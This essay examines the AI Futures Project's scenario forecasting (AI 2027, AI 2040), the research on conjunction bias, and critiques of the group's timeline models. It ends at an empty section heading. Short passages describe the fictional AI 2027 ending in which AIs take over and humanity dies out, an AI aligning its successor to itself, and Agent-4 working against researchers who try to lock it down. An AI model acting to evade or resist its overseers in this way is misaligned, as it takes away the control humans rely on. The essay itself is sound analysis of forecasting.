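# Why the AI Futures Project writes scenarios: detailed stories as a tool for AI forecasting and governance

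## What is the AI Futures Project, and why does it write stories about the future?

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit research group in the United States that forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024. He had worked there on governance and scenario planning, and he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast the following year, this meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. The group's funding comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one major individual donor. In an update to a public funding proposal, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

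The AI Futures Project focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a blog post announcing the group's scenario of that name, gives its mission as helping to "make AGI go well". On its early website, the group said it wanted policymakers, AI companies, safety researchers and the public to make sense of what was coming so that they could act on it. It also conceded there that any forecast as specific as its own would "inevitably be inaccurate".

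The AI Futures Project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a story published in April 2025 about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company races on, the AIs take over, and humanity dies out. In the other, it slows down and humans stay in control, though very few people hold that power. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026. It describes a course the group recommends, in which a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict that adopting it would have the consequences they describe.

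A scenario here is a concrete, dated story of how events might unfold, written step by step. A probability estimate is a number for how likely a defined event is, usually by a stated date. The group produces both, sometimes on the same question. One example is when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the cognitive work of AI research better and faster than the best human. In AI 2027, it arrives in August 2027, five months after an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and four months before superintelligence. Writing that scenario meant deciding what each system does and how companies and governments react. An estimate gives only a probability and a date. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of such a system before 2029 at 50%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that he and all his co-authors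 now thought it likely to come in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

A probability doesn't explain how an event would happen, but a story has no good way to express doubt. A narrator can hardly write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", an example from the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The title of AI 2027 had this problem from the start. 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates with even odds either side, were later. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work and that other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an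 80th-percentile fast scenario, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027. In November 2025, the team added a note to the website to prevent that misreading.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo had been writing this way since 2021. That June, he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop on "vignettes", short plausible histories of the years ahead. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) credited the idea to John Salvatier and explained that participants write a history, read one another's, criticize the implausible parts, revise and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent, or even realistic views to start with. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) adds that they should continue until the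 complaints about realism subside.

AI Impacts hoped to collect many stories, of safe futures as well as extinctions, that would cover the range of possibilities and so reduce bias, though it admitted it had no systematic way of choosing which ones got written. That aim is now less prominent. The AI Futures Project explored many branches while preparing AI 2027 and offers prizes for rival scenarios, but it published one story with two endings, which can't correct bias the way a large and varied collection might.

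For the workshop Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted that August. The procedure is easy to state:

1. Write a history of 2022.
2. Take it as given, as though it had happened. In the language of probability, condition on it.
3. Ask what would most plausibly come next, and write 2023.
4. Take both years as given, write 2024, and so on.

He aimed to describe a path for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. This standard has to be modest because the chance of the whole path is the chance of the first year multiplied by the chance of each later year given the ones before. If each of five years has a 70% chance, the whole path has about a 17% chance.

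The Diplomacy episode shows how events in one year build on those of an earlier year. In the 2025 chapter, AIs learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts do, because researchers have found a way to combine language models with game-playing systems. In the 2026 chapter, the same technology finally makes AI assistants work. Assistants did arrive, but by another route, as Kokotajlo conceded to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk.

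Kokotajlo complained mainly that people write most other stories backwards. The author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future and "isn't trying to entertain anyone". He also thought serious discussion of AI was too abstract. Even the stories by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that people had found helpful lacked dates, durations and numbers. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had said he could not write even one consistent year-by-year path except for a "ridiculously fast takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Kokotajlo found it hard too. He had to make things up, then kept asking himself what would really happen, and at many points he settled for something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

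Writing forwards guards against bending events towards a dramatic finish, but it offers much less protection against the author's starting beliefs. In a later note on the essay, Kokotajlo explained that his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI takes over in an unfinished chapter on 2027. He had stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover confusing to write and wanted to publish the rest online. He said the trends and models he was working from already predicted that outcome, and the story added detail to them. The procedure can therefore show an author or a reader where a set of trends leads, but it can't establish whether those trends will hold.

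### From workshop to AI 2027

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who is now one of the group's research leads, tried a version with other people. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, which he wrote in March 2024, describes how participants wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to superintelligence, then revised it in groups of three. To tie the stories to probabilities, the organisers had readers suppose that someone's scenario had come true up to, for example, the third stage. Readers then estimated their median date for superintelligence and the chances of human disempowerment and of a good future.

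Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the exercise was a good use of their time, and they generally got more out of the writing than the discussion. Lifland was less enthusiastic and thought it was mostly useful for getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. Romeo Dean, who later co-authored AI 2027, helped run a modified session for a student group. He dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom and thought this improved the session. Nobody checked whether the participants' forecasts improved.

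For AI 2027, the team used the same forward procedure but put far more work into it. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean and Thomas Larsen wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies or AIs, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. Up to the end of 2026, the story relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the authors warn that their uncertainty grows substantially. Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

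The authors wrote the two endings in different ways. They say they were not trying to reach any particular outcome in the first, the race, and at each step asked what would most plausibly happen next. They wrote the hopeful ending afterwards, and it took several rewrites. For that one they started from the same fork and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They had fixed the outcome and looked for a path to it, which is close to the practice Kokotajlo had objected to in 2021.

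I would not call that a fault in itself, since what would have to happen for things to go well is an excellent question.

The two endings are different kinds of evidence. The race ending is the authors' best guess at what will happen, while the slowdown ending is the most likely success they could think of, which they could have written just as well if they thought success very unlikely. *AI 2040* is even further from a prediction, since it starts with a chosen policy and then works out what would follow.

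### What the authors think stories are for

The authors call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth attempting, much as the US military games out a war over Taiwan, and they give several reasons.

One benefit is that writing out the whole picture raises questions nobody had asked. Kokotajlo's favourite example is a passage in the 2021 essay on "chatbot class consciousness", a play on the Marxist term. He had supposed that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026. He reasoned that many would ask the chatbots what they felt and wanted, that companies would train away the embarrassing answers, and that some settled story about what chatbots are would emerge. He guessed that it would be a story of feelings and grievances, because users would find denials boring. He told Collier that he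 only thought to ask the question once he had reached that point in the scenario. He now rates his answer partly right and partly wrong, and the question has held up better. Readers can benefit too. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the funding proposal that AI 2027 had made him more aware of considerations such as whether an AI would try to align its successor to itself. He was also making a small donation at the time, so he was not a neutral judge.

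Writing a scenario can also change how likely an outcome seems. Someone who dismissed one as crazy may work through it and find that each step makes sense. Someone else may try to write down the future they expect and find plot holes they can't fix. Kokotajlo says the adjustment can go either way. That matters because a method that only made its subject seem more likely would be a poor way to forecast, and the group admits that people tend to rate easily imagined events as more probable.

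Another reason to write scenarios is that abstract terms cause confusion. Kokotajlo thinks people often talk past each other when they argue over "fast versus slow takeoff", or over a "multipolar" versus a "unipolar" world (many centres of power or one). If each person wrote a story, they could see whether they disagreed at all, and in which month their stories diverged. This reason seems to me the hardest to dispute, because the comparison is useful even when both stories are wrong.

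The authors also make concrete predictions and urge critics to put their disagreements on record, hoping that people can judge years later who was right. Stories serve this purpose only partly. Lifland noted in his workshop write-up that qualitative forecasts have both advantages and disadvantages compared with forecasts that have a clear test, and Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 predictions about chip factories had been "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly.

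Collier asked him what narrative offers that bounded, numerical forecasting does not. He replied that traditional forecasting is great and he encourages everyone to do it, but that scenarios are "a complement to it rather than a substitute". He granted that a fully fleshed-out story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims. The AI Futures Project does both, and its home page shows its members' probability distributions for when AI will fully automate software engineering alongside links to the scenarios.

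### From story to decision

None of those reasons yet explains how a story would make AGI go better. For that the group needs a theory of change, an account of how its work should lead to the result it wants. The 2025 funding proposal contains most of one, and the early website supplies the last step:

1. Many people in influential positions barely pay attention to AGI.
2. Hundreds of others do work on it, through research, government or legislation, but often make foreseeable mistakes because they lack a detailed understanding of how it might go. They underestimate the effect of AI that companies use internally, for example, or give too little weight to the US executive branch.
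3. "Full-stack" forecasts, which cover real-world uses, alignment and geopolitics as well as trends in computing power, supply that understanding, and recommendations build on them.
4. The group brings both to the people who matter, who take notice.
5. Those people make better decisions.

Two of these links are claims about knowledge: that people already working on AGI make mistakes because they lack detail, and that a scenario gives them a more accurate picture than they had. Both could be true even if nobody outside the field read the scenarios. The claims about influence are that powerful people aren't paying attention, that the group's work gets their attention, and that they then act differently. A good forecasting record is not evidence for any of these influence claims. Whether the resulting decisions are better depends on both kinds of claim.

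Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation for AI 2027 was "to sort of wake up the world" to what the AI companies were trying to build and what many of their own researchers expected. Alexander hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Specific objections are useful even if the timeline is wrong. But a well-told story might make a short timeline feel plausible whether or not it is right, which is useful only if it is right.

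## Do detailed stories improve forecasts or distort them?

Every detail an author adds to a story lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Suppose a story says that an American company automates its AI research in 2027 and that China steals the company's best model. The two events together can't be more probable than the first alone, because every future that contains both also contains the first. But the theft gives both countries a reason to hurry, which makes the longer story more coherent, and readers can easily find it more believable than the shorter one. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

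### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The psychologists then asked the students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

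Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To check, the psychologists had another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the combination higher. When they offered a $10 bet on one statement or the other, 56% still picked the combination. Training in statistics helped more, with the rate falling to 36% among graduate students who had taken several courses. Asking how many people fit each description, instead of how probable it is, also greatly reduces the error.

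Professional forecasters did no better than students on questions about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

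Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which estimate was more accurate. People who saw the bare question may not have thought of Poland, in which case the story corrected an oversight. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of assessing probabilities. They gave the example of a lawyer who guesses at a motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and so more convincing, but it can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

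Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect, even without an argument. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Some students also had to explain the imagined event, but this made no difference to their answers. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to judge an event more likely because it is easy to imagine. Carroll's result is a problem for authors who want only the reasoning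 in a story to influence readers.

### What happens when people work with scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting experts' political predictions, also put some of those experts through scenario exercises. The blogger Jason Collins describes one, about the possible break-up of Canada, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, his review of the resulting book. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100%, as they should. They then considered more specific branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities they gave these added up to 158% on average.

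The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, gave probabilities that added up to 209%. Foxes had been better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea. After the exercise, the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 100% again, but the foxes' forecasts were now only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that the exercise raised people's probabilities for things that didn't happen, and that foxes specialising in the country concerned were the most susceptible. He quotes Tetlock's explanation that as the branches become vivid, it gets "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

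Tetlock's experts thought through many futures, and each came to seem more likely, whereas readers of AI 2027 get one future with two endings. The closest evidence on the effect of reading a single scenario is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), a study by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, who ran workshops for American transport planning agencies. Executives, officials and other invited experts judged proposed roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each then studied one scenario and judged the investments again, then heard about the other scenarios and judged the investments a third time.

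After a single scenario, experts became more favourable to an investment that would be useful in it and less favourable to one that would be wasteful. After several scenarios, most judgements had changed, but the changes in confidence cancelled out. At one port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments. There was no control group, because the agencies needed the results for real plans. Still, the shift towards whichever future people happened to draw is worrying for anyone publishing just one scenario, because it improves judgement only if that future deserves the extra weight.

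Scenario consultants have long claimed that their method reduces overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that reached opposite results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident, but his experiment had no control group. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in their long-range forecasts.

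Schoemaker explained his result by suggesting that scenarios use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. If he is right, a scenario's effect depends on what the reader already believes. AI 2027 might improve the estimate of someone who had dismissed superintelligence this decade as impossible, but worsen the estimate of someone who already thought it very likely.

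A later controlled experiment was less encouraging. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students forecast demand for phones and tablets from charts of past sales. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The forecasts of students given scenarios missed by about 24 units on average, compared with 17 for those who saw only the charts, and both groups were equally overconfident. Students given scenarios seemed to rely on whichever one matched the latest movement in sales and ignore the other. But the test was harsh, because the researchers had generated the sales figures as random variation around a constant, so the scenarios contained nothing that could have helped.

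The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, to training in probability, or to no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Forecasters trained in scenarios were more accurate than those with no training, and those trained in probability were the most accurate. Among people working alone, the scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

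Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the scenario course warned against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the error his experts had made. It also taught people to use decision trees and to avoid overpredicting change. So the tournament is evidence that learning to build several futures and check them against one another improves forecasts, on questions that stayed open for about three months on average. It is much weaker evidence that reading one finished story about the next several years does. If AI 2027 improved anyone's forecasts, it is more likely to have improved its authors' than its readers'.

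### Marcus's four in a hundred billion

Gary Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario* applied some of this psychology to the project itself in 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, liked the aim of getting people to act, but he thought the scenario used narrative technique in place of evidence. His best example is how AI 2027 handles technical breakthroughs. Where a reader might ask how anyone built Agent-3, one of the story's AI systems, the scene moves to the president's advisers, who have seen it in a briefing. He also thought the interactive graphs and citations made a thriller look like science. When AI 2027 launched, Astral Codex Ten had presented the detail and supporting research as the project's advantages over earlier scenarios.

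Marcus then tried to estimate the story's probability. He assumed that eight things must happen for it to come true, that each has a 5% chance, and that they are independent. Multiplying gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he concluded was far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

He chose the 5% for illustration, and thought it generous "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous". Almost everything depends on it:

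| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The assumption that the steps are independent matters just as much. An AI that outdoes every human AI researcher may look very unlikely today, but much less so in a world that already has an AI better than every human programmer. The probability of each later step should therefore be estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened, as in Kokotajlo's year-by-year method. If, to use invented numbers again, the first step keeps Marcus's 5% and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the steps before it have occurred, the whole story has a probability of about 1%, some 270 million times his answer. Dependence can also make the story less likely, since an alarming early step might make governments more likely to intervene before the next one.

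A larger problem is that Marcus calculated the chance of one exact story, down to the human-like creatures that the victorious AIs keep in offices. Most readers care about whether AI takes control from humans at all, which could happen in other ways. The chance of a takeover is the sum of the chances of every separate route to it, so a hundred routes with a 0.2% chance each would give 20%. Many detailed stories also end with humans still in charge, and each of those is improbable too. Multiplying the chances of each step in one story therefore gives no reason to think a takeover likely or unlikely. Marcus partly concedes this when he writes that a missed step moves the timeline back, which implies that the catastrophe could still happen later.

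Some of the doubts behind his 5% look weaker now. Marcus expected AI agents that help with AI research to remain half-working demonstrations for years. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Marcus also pointed out that GPT-5 had still not appeared after more than two years. OpenAI released it that August and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. He quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis mocking the idea of AI with "PhD-level knowledge of every field". In "TheoPhysEval", Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested one difficult field, theoretical physics, and found that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations.

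His doubts about particular dates were more accurate. He thought agents were unlikely to be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and Anthropic estimated that Claude was still leading less than 1% of such work in February 2026. He was also right that models would keep making things up. Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

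### What the 2027 meant

Marcus noticed that the project's own timelines appendix didn't support a firm date either. Only one of its three forecasts gave even odds of superhuman coding by 2027. The authors agreed, since their medians were later than their modal year. Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years. The modal year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 25%.

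Writing forward tends to produce a story set near the mode. The AI Futures Project explained why in a post a few weeks after publication, replying to an alternative timeline in which several shocks delay AI. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. An author who always writes down the most likely next step leaves out all three, because each probably won't happen. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The story therefore has fewer disruptions than the future probably will. Big surprises also seem more likely to delay AI than to speed it up by as much, so AI progress in the story is too fast.

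Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that scenarios favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

The 66% figure assumes that the three shocks are independent. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too, and if the three shocks always came together, the figure would be only 30%. The size of a shock also matters. The technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The authors replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth would make up for a 17% rise in costs in roughly six weeks. Only much larger shocks would put the median years after the mode.

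Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, later complained that the title "AI 2027" gained short-term attention but would damage credibility that the team would need when 2027 came. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. They had held a survey to pick the name. Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third, and in hindsight he thought that only the third would have been an improvement. Others objected to that title because the story has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, or because a title without the year would have drawn less attention. One commenter found the timeline too aggressive but wasn't worried about the title. He argued that nobody will hold it against the team if AI is plainly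 transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped them if it isn't.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. A year in a title looks like a forecast, and an explanation on the website reaches only those who read it. In April 2025 the title misled readers about what the authors believed, though their forecasts have since moved much closer to the year it names.

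### What the authors concede

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, admits that writing a concrete story can make its author more confident while parts of the story remain confused. A story also doesn't show which details the argument depends on, so debates can get stuck on minor ones. A footnote acknowledges that the simulation heuristic can lead authors to overrate the likelihood of the futures they have written. The paper describes anchoring, or giving too much weight to one scenario, as perhaps the biggest risk.

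The AI Futures Project proposes remedies for most of these problems. Writers can use footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements to show which claims are firm and which matter. Outside reviewers can find the confused parts. To counter anchoring, the project recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and it wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

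The supplements help careful readers, and Marcus himself called the timelines appendix thoughtful. But he also called it hidden, and studies by Carroll and by Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the main story will influence readers regardless of what the appendix contains. Writing many scenarios is the more promising remedy, if someone also checks that their probabilities add up.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on fictional AI scenarios in security policy, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) agree that a single scenario makes anchoring more likely. They add that officials given several scenarios may still fix on one, and that frightening stories lead people to ignore probability altogether. They cite the nuclear war scenarios the think tank RAND was using in 1960, 90% of which assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely way for a war to start. They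 still see a use for fiction. A 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and confusion between state and federal government, and those lessons didn't depend on the attack being likely.

As a safeguard, they advise writers to change as little about the future as possible and to avoid, for example, machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. That rule would have excluded the Diplomacy episode in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, yet AI reached human level at the game the next year. A scenario limited to existing methods is easier to defend, but it will often be wrong because the field moves so fast.

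### One sample from many

Some defenders of AI 2027 think that critics of its details misunderstand what the details are for. They say a forecaster's real view is a wide range of possible futures, each very uncertain, and that the easiest way to explain this view to outsiders is to pick one of those futures and write it up. In their view, the details make the story concrete and don't need to be correct. People who try to explain AI risk to friends often report being asked for a story of how it could happen from beginning to end.

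This is a reasonable defence of storytelling, but it doesn't describe how the team wrote AI 2027. If three independent shocks each had a 30% chance of happening, about two random samples in three would include at least one, whereas a story built from the most likely next steps would include none. A single story also can't show readers the range of possible outcomes, however an author chooses it. For that they need the probability estimates or many more stories.

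The defence also fits poorly with the authors' stated goal on the AI 2027 website, which is "predictive accuracy". If the story is a forecast, its details should count for or against it as the dates pass. If it is mainly a way of communicating, it should be judged by whether readers come away with better estimates of what might happen, which none of the experiments above measured for stories about AI. One story can serve both purposes, but only if readers can tell which details the authors intend as predictions.

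## How does the project invite disagreement, and how have its predictions held up?

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it offered to pay people who could show that the scenario was wrong. Finding an error would earn $100. Changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, would earn at least $250. Anyone who disputed a forecast could also propose a bet. A high-quality alternative scenario would earn $2,500, and the authors named three earlier ones that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

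The page with these terms lists no payments, so it doesn't show how much the project has paid in total or whether anyone has won a scenario prize. The team has reported paying $500 each to Peter Johnson and to a computational physicist who writes as titotal, for finding mistakes in its model of AI timelines. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the entries to the scenario contest "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped" and that he would have liked more work that built on AI 2027.

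Within weeks of publication, the AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets. In one, Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that no AI would become a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, as judge. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, so by his forecast the team was more likely to lose.

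The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, as judged in April 2028. He pays $800 if he is wrong and collects $100 if he is right. The judges will be drawn from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI models of the day. The team breaks even if AI 2027 has a one-in-nine chance of being at least as accurate as the essay. The colleague who announced the bet joked that the team was still giving its money away, a modest expectation for a scenario whose goal is predictive accuracy. But its predictions are harder to get right, because the essay mostly extended ordinary trends, while AI 2027 continues past the point where AI automates AI research.

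Most of the other proposed bets were about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team asked instead for conditional bets about what would follow if one happened. These would be more informative, because a hundred bets on the same date can't test the team's predictions about governments or what AIs will want.

### Rival stories

Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* was the kind of response the authors had hoped for. It starts from their scenario, but a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors agreed that this could happen but didn't change their scenario. They had left out such shocks because each was unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that they should perhaps have included more wild events, though each one would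 have been easy for critics to attack.

David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas early on, wrote another branch of AI 2027, and the authors linked to it from their website. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog. AI 2027 barely covers a contest among several American AIs, because it puts one American company well ahead of its rivals.

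Other readers objected to single steps in the plot. In AI 2027, researchers catch an AI called Agent-4 working against them and lock down the memory that its copies share. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why such a capable AI wouldn't try to stop them. Kokotajlo said this was a good objection and that he had already considered it. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that Dai could treat the problem as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. A general argument about AI risk would not have exposed this weakness, because it wouldn't have needed to include the lockdown.

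### A curve that always reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most detailed technical objection. It examines the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, especially a version based on "time horizons". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had found that this horizon was growing exponentially, doubling every few months.

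The authors gave a little under half their weight to something faster. In this "superexponential" case, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, is then less than

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where it starts or what horizon an AI needs to count as a superhuman coder. To demonstrate the problem, Johnson cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

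titotal also objected that the authors had treated the 10% figure as certain without explaining where it came from. One of their arguments for faster growth even pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delay is shrinking, progress measured by release dates looks faster than it really is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

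The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits several mistakes but defends the curve. Time horizons are measured against people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the curve has to reach infinity at some point. The project now thinks it should have given the superexponential case more weight. The argument is a good answer to the complaint that infinity is absurd, but it doesn't justify the 10% or show that the faster growth has already begun.

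Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the model's median by nine months. All the corrections, including those based on Johnson's points and a few small fixes of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team left the story as it was because changing its dates would have taken a lot of work, as Lifland explained to AXRP, and because the timelines model had mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning, not to generate the plot.

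### What critics owe

titotal wrote that he was "not going to propose an alternate model", because his own would be shaky too and precise yearly forecasts encourage overconfidence. He advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Kokotajlo has compared scenarios with equally detailed alternatives since 2021, and he has a reason to insist on it. A critic who says only that things will probably go slower has made a claim that is more likely to be true simply because it contains less. To compare the two fairly, someone has to write out the slower future in the same detail.

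Lifland added that nobody can avoid having a view. Law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a career, so a student who ignores AGI when applying is in effect assuming it is far away. Claiming "extreme uncertainty" doesn't help much by itself. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and these would lead to very different plans.

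These are good arguments against having no forecast, but they don't mean a critic has to supply one. Johnson exposed a serious flaw by changing one number. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a published commentary that one American company would pull ahead and that China would suddenly "wake up" to the need to catch up. The authors replied that most industries have a leader, and that even a small lead would become a large gap during an intelligence explosion. By the authors' own later gradings, Harms has been right on both points so far.

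A critic who claims that AGI is decades away is making a forecast, so it is fair to ask what happens in the meantime. titotal entered the scenario contest with a story called *Slopworld*, but he said it wasn't a forecast. The AI Futures Project praised it anyway. When people think the details are unknowable, a prize for detailed scenarios will mostly lead them to write stories they don't believe.

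### The 2021 essay

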